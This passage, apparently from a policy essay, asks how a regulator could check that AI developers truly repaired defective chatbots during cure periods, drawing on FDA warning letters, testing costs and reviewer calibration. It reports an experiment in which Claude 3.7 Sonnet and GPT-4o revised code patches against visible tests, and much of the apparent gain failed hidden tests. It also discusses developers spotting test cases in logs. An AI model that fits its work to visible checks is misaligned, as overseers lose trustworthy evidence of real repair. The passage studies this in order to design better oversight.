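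FDA inspectors sometimes object that a company has treated a symptom. In a warning letter reproduced by the compliance firm Ofni Systems, the agency told a manufacturer that its software update for faulty resistors was "only a method of detection and will not prevent resistor failures". The update resembles a filter that detects the chatbot's bad answers but leaves the model unchanged. Another letter, in Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter*, went to a company that had approved design changes without recording any check that they worked.

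Such criticism is common but mostly about procedures. From 2013 to 2019, the FDA cited 407 violations of these rules in 355 warning letters. Of those violations, 293 (72%) concerned a failure to establish or maintain procedures, 18 concerned verification, and 8 concerned the investigation of causes. These figures don't show what share of inspected companies fell short, and they leave out problems too minor for a warning letter. The counts for verification and causes are probably low because an inspector can prove that a procedure is missing more easily than that an investigation was poor, though companies may instead have done that work well.

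If an attorney general asked AI developers for a written procedure on root causes, every developer would probably provide one. The records are more useful alongside a variant test. If the model fails, they may show which step went wrong, and if it passes, they show whether the developer knows why. The developer could also get an outside opinion before the cure period ends. Stone advises software vendors to share a planned fix early with the person who reported the vulnerability, so that person can check whether it covers the root cause.

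### Cost, secrecy and training to the test

Testing is expensive. An expert needs about 16 minutes to judge one software patch, according to a figure that Wang and colleagues cite. A chatbot's answer is quicker to read, but there are hundreds of them. If two people each spend five minutes on every answer from the old and new models, the work takes

600 × 5 × 2 = 6,000 minutes

or 100 hours. The imaginary attorney general's office with 2,000 hours a year could send 100 notices at 20 hours each. If it also tested every cure, a case would take 120 hours and the office could handle only 16. For supporters of cure windows, who want many notices, that is a serious loss.

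The office could test a random share of cures instead. In the worked example with renewed windows, a developer that keeps making narrow fixes expects to pay 3, and one that retrains pays 8. If a failed test brings the penalty of 12 and an order to retrain, retraining at the start is cheaper when the chance of a test is above about 28%. If the office tested 30% of cures, the average case would take 50 hours, and the office could handle 40 cases a year. The 28% figure assumes that the test always exposes a narrow fix, and real penalties may be too small to deter narrow fixes. An AI model could do much of the reading if people checked a sample of its judgments, which would let the office test more cures.

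A variant test mostly requires the same access that any user has, so developers would have little reason to object that it exposes their secrets. The tester's cases are harder to protect, because the developer can find them in its logs once the tester runs them on the developer's servers. If the tester runs them on the old model before the repair, the developer may see the whole test in advance. Testing both models after the repair would be safer, provided that the developer keeps the old one available. A company that faces a penalty should be able to see the evidence against it, so the regulator would then have to hand over the failed cases and write new ones for any later test.

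Wu and colleagues review an experiment in which AI models repaired programs using tests written by another AI system, and the repairs were then checked against separate hidden tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first produced 229 patches that passed the visible tests, but 50 of them failed the hidden ones. After the model revised its work against the visible tests, 251 patches passed those tests, but 64 of them failed the hidden ones. The revision therefore raised the number of patches that passed the visible tests by 22, but the number that passed both sets by only 8. With GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9. For both models, more than half of the apparent gain was in patches that failed the hidden tests, and checking only the visible tests would not have revealed this.

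Writing good test cases takes skill that few attorneys general have on their staff. In another benchmark that Wu and colleagues describe, the best AI-written tests reproduced the known bug in 59% of tasks, but they also accepted every good patch and rejected every bad one in only 9% of tasks. At DEF CON, McGregor and colleagues needed legal experts for some reports, and for others they had to work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. An office without such staff would have to hire outside testers, as it might hire an accountant in a fraud case.

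A careless test can also fail a developer that has made a good repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one particular change can reject other valid solutions. Wu and colleagues report that when Yu and colleagues checked their own stronger tests, they found problems of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected or removed the tests.

To measure how strict the maintainers were as reviewers, METR mixed the AI patches with human-written ones that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers weren't told which were which, and they approved only 68% of the human-written patches. METR then judged the AI patches against that figure instead of 100%. A regulator could do the same by mixing in answers from a chatbot that doesn't have the defect. If reviewers object to 3% of those answers and 3% of the repaired chatbot's, the test has found no difference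 between the two chatbots.
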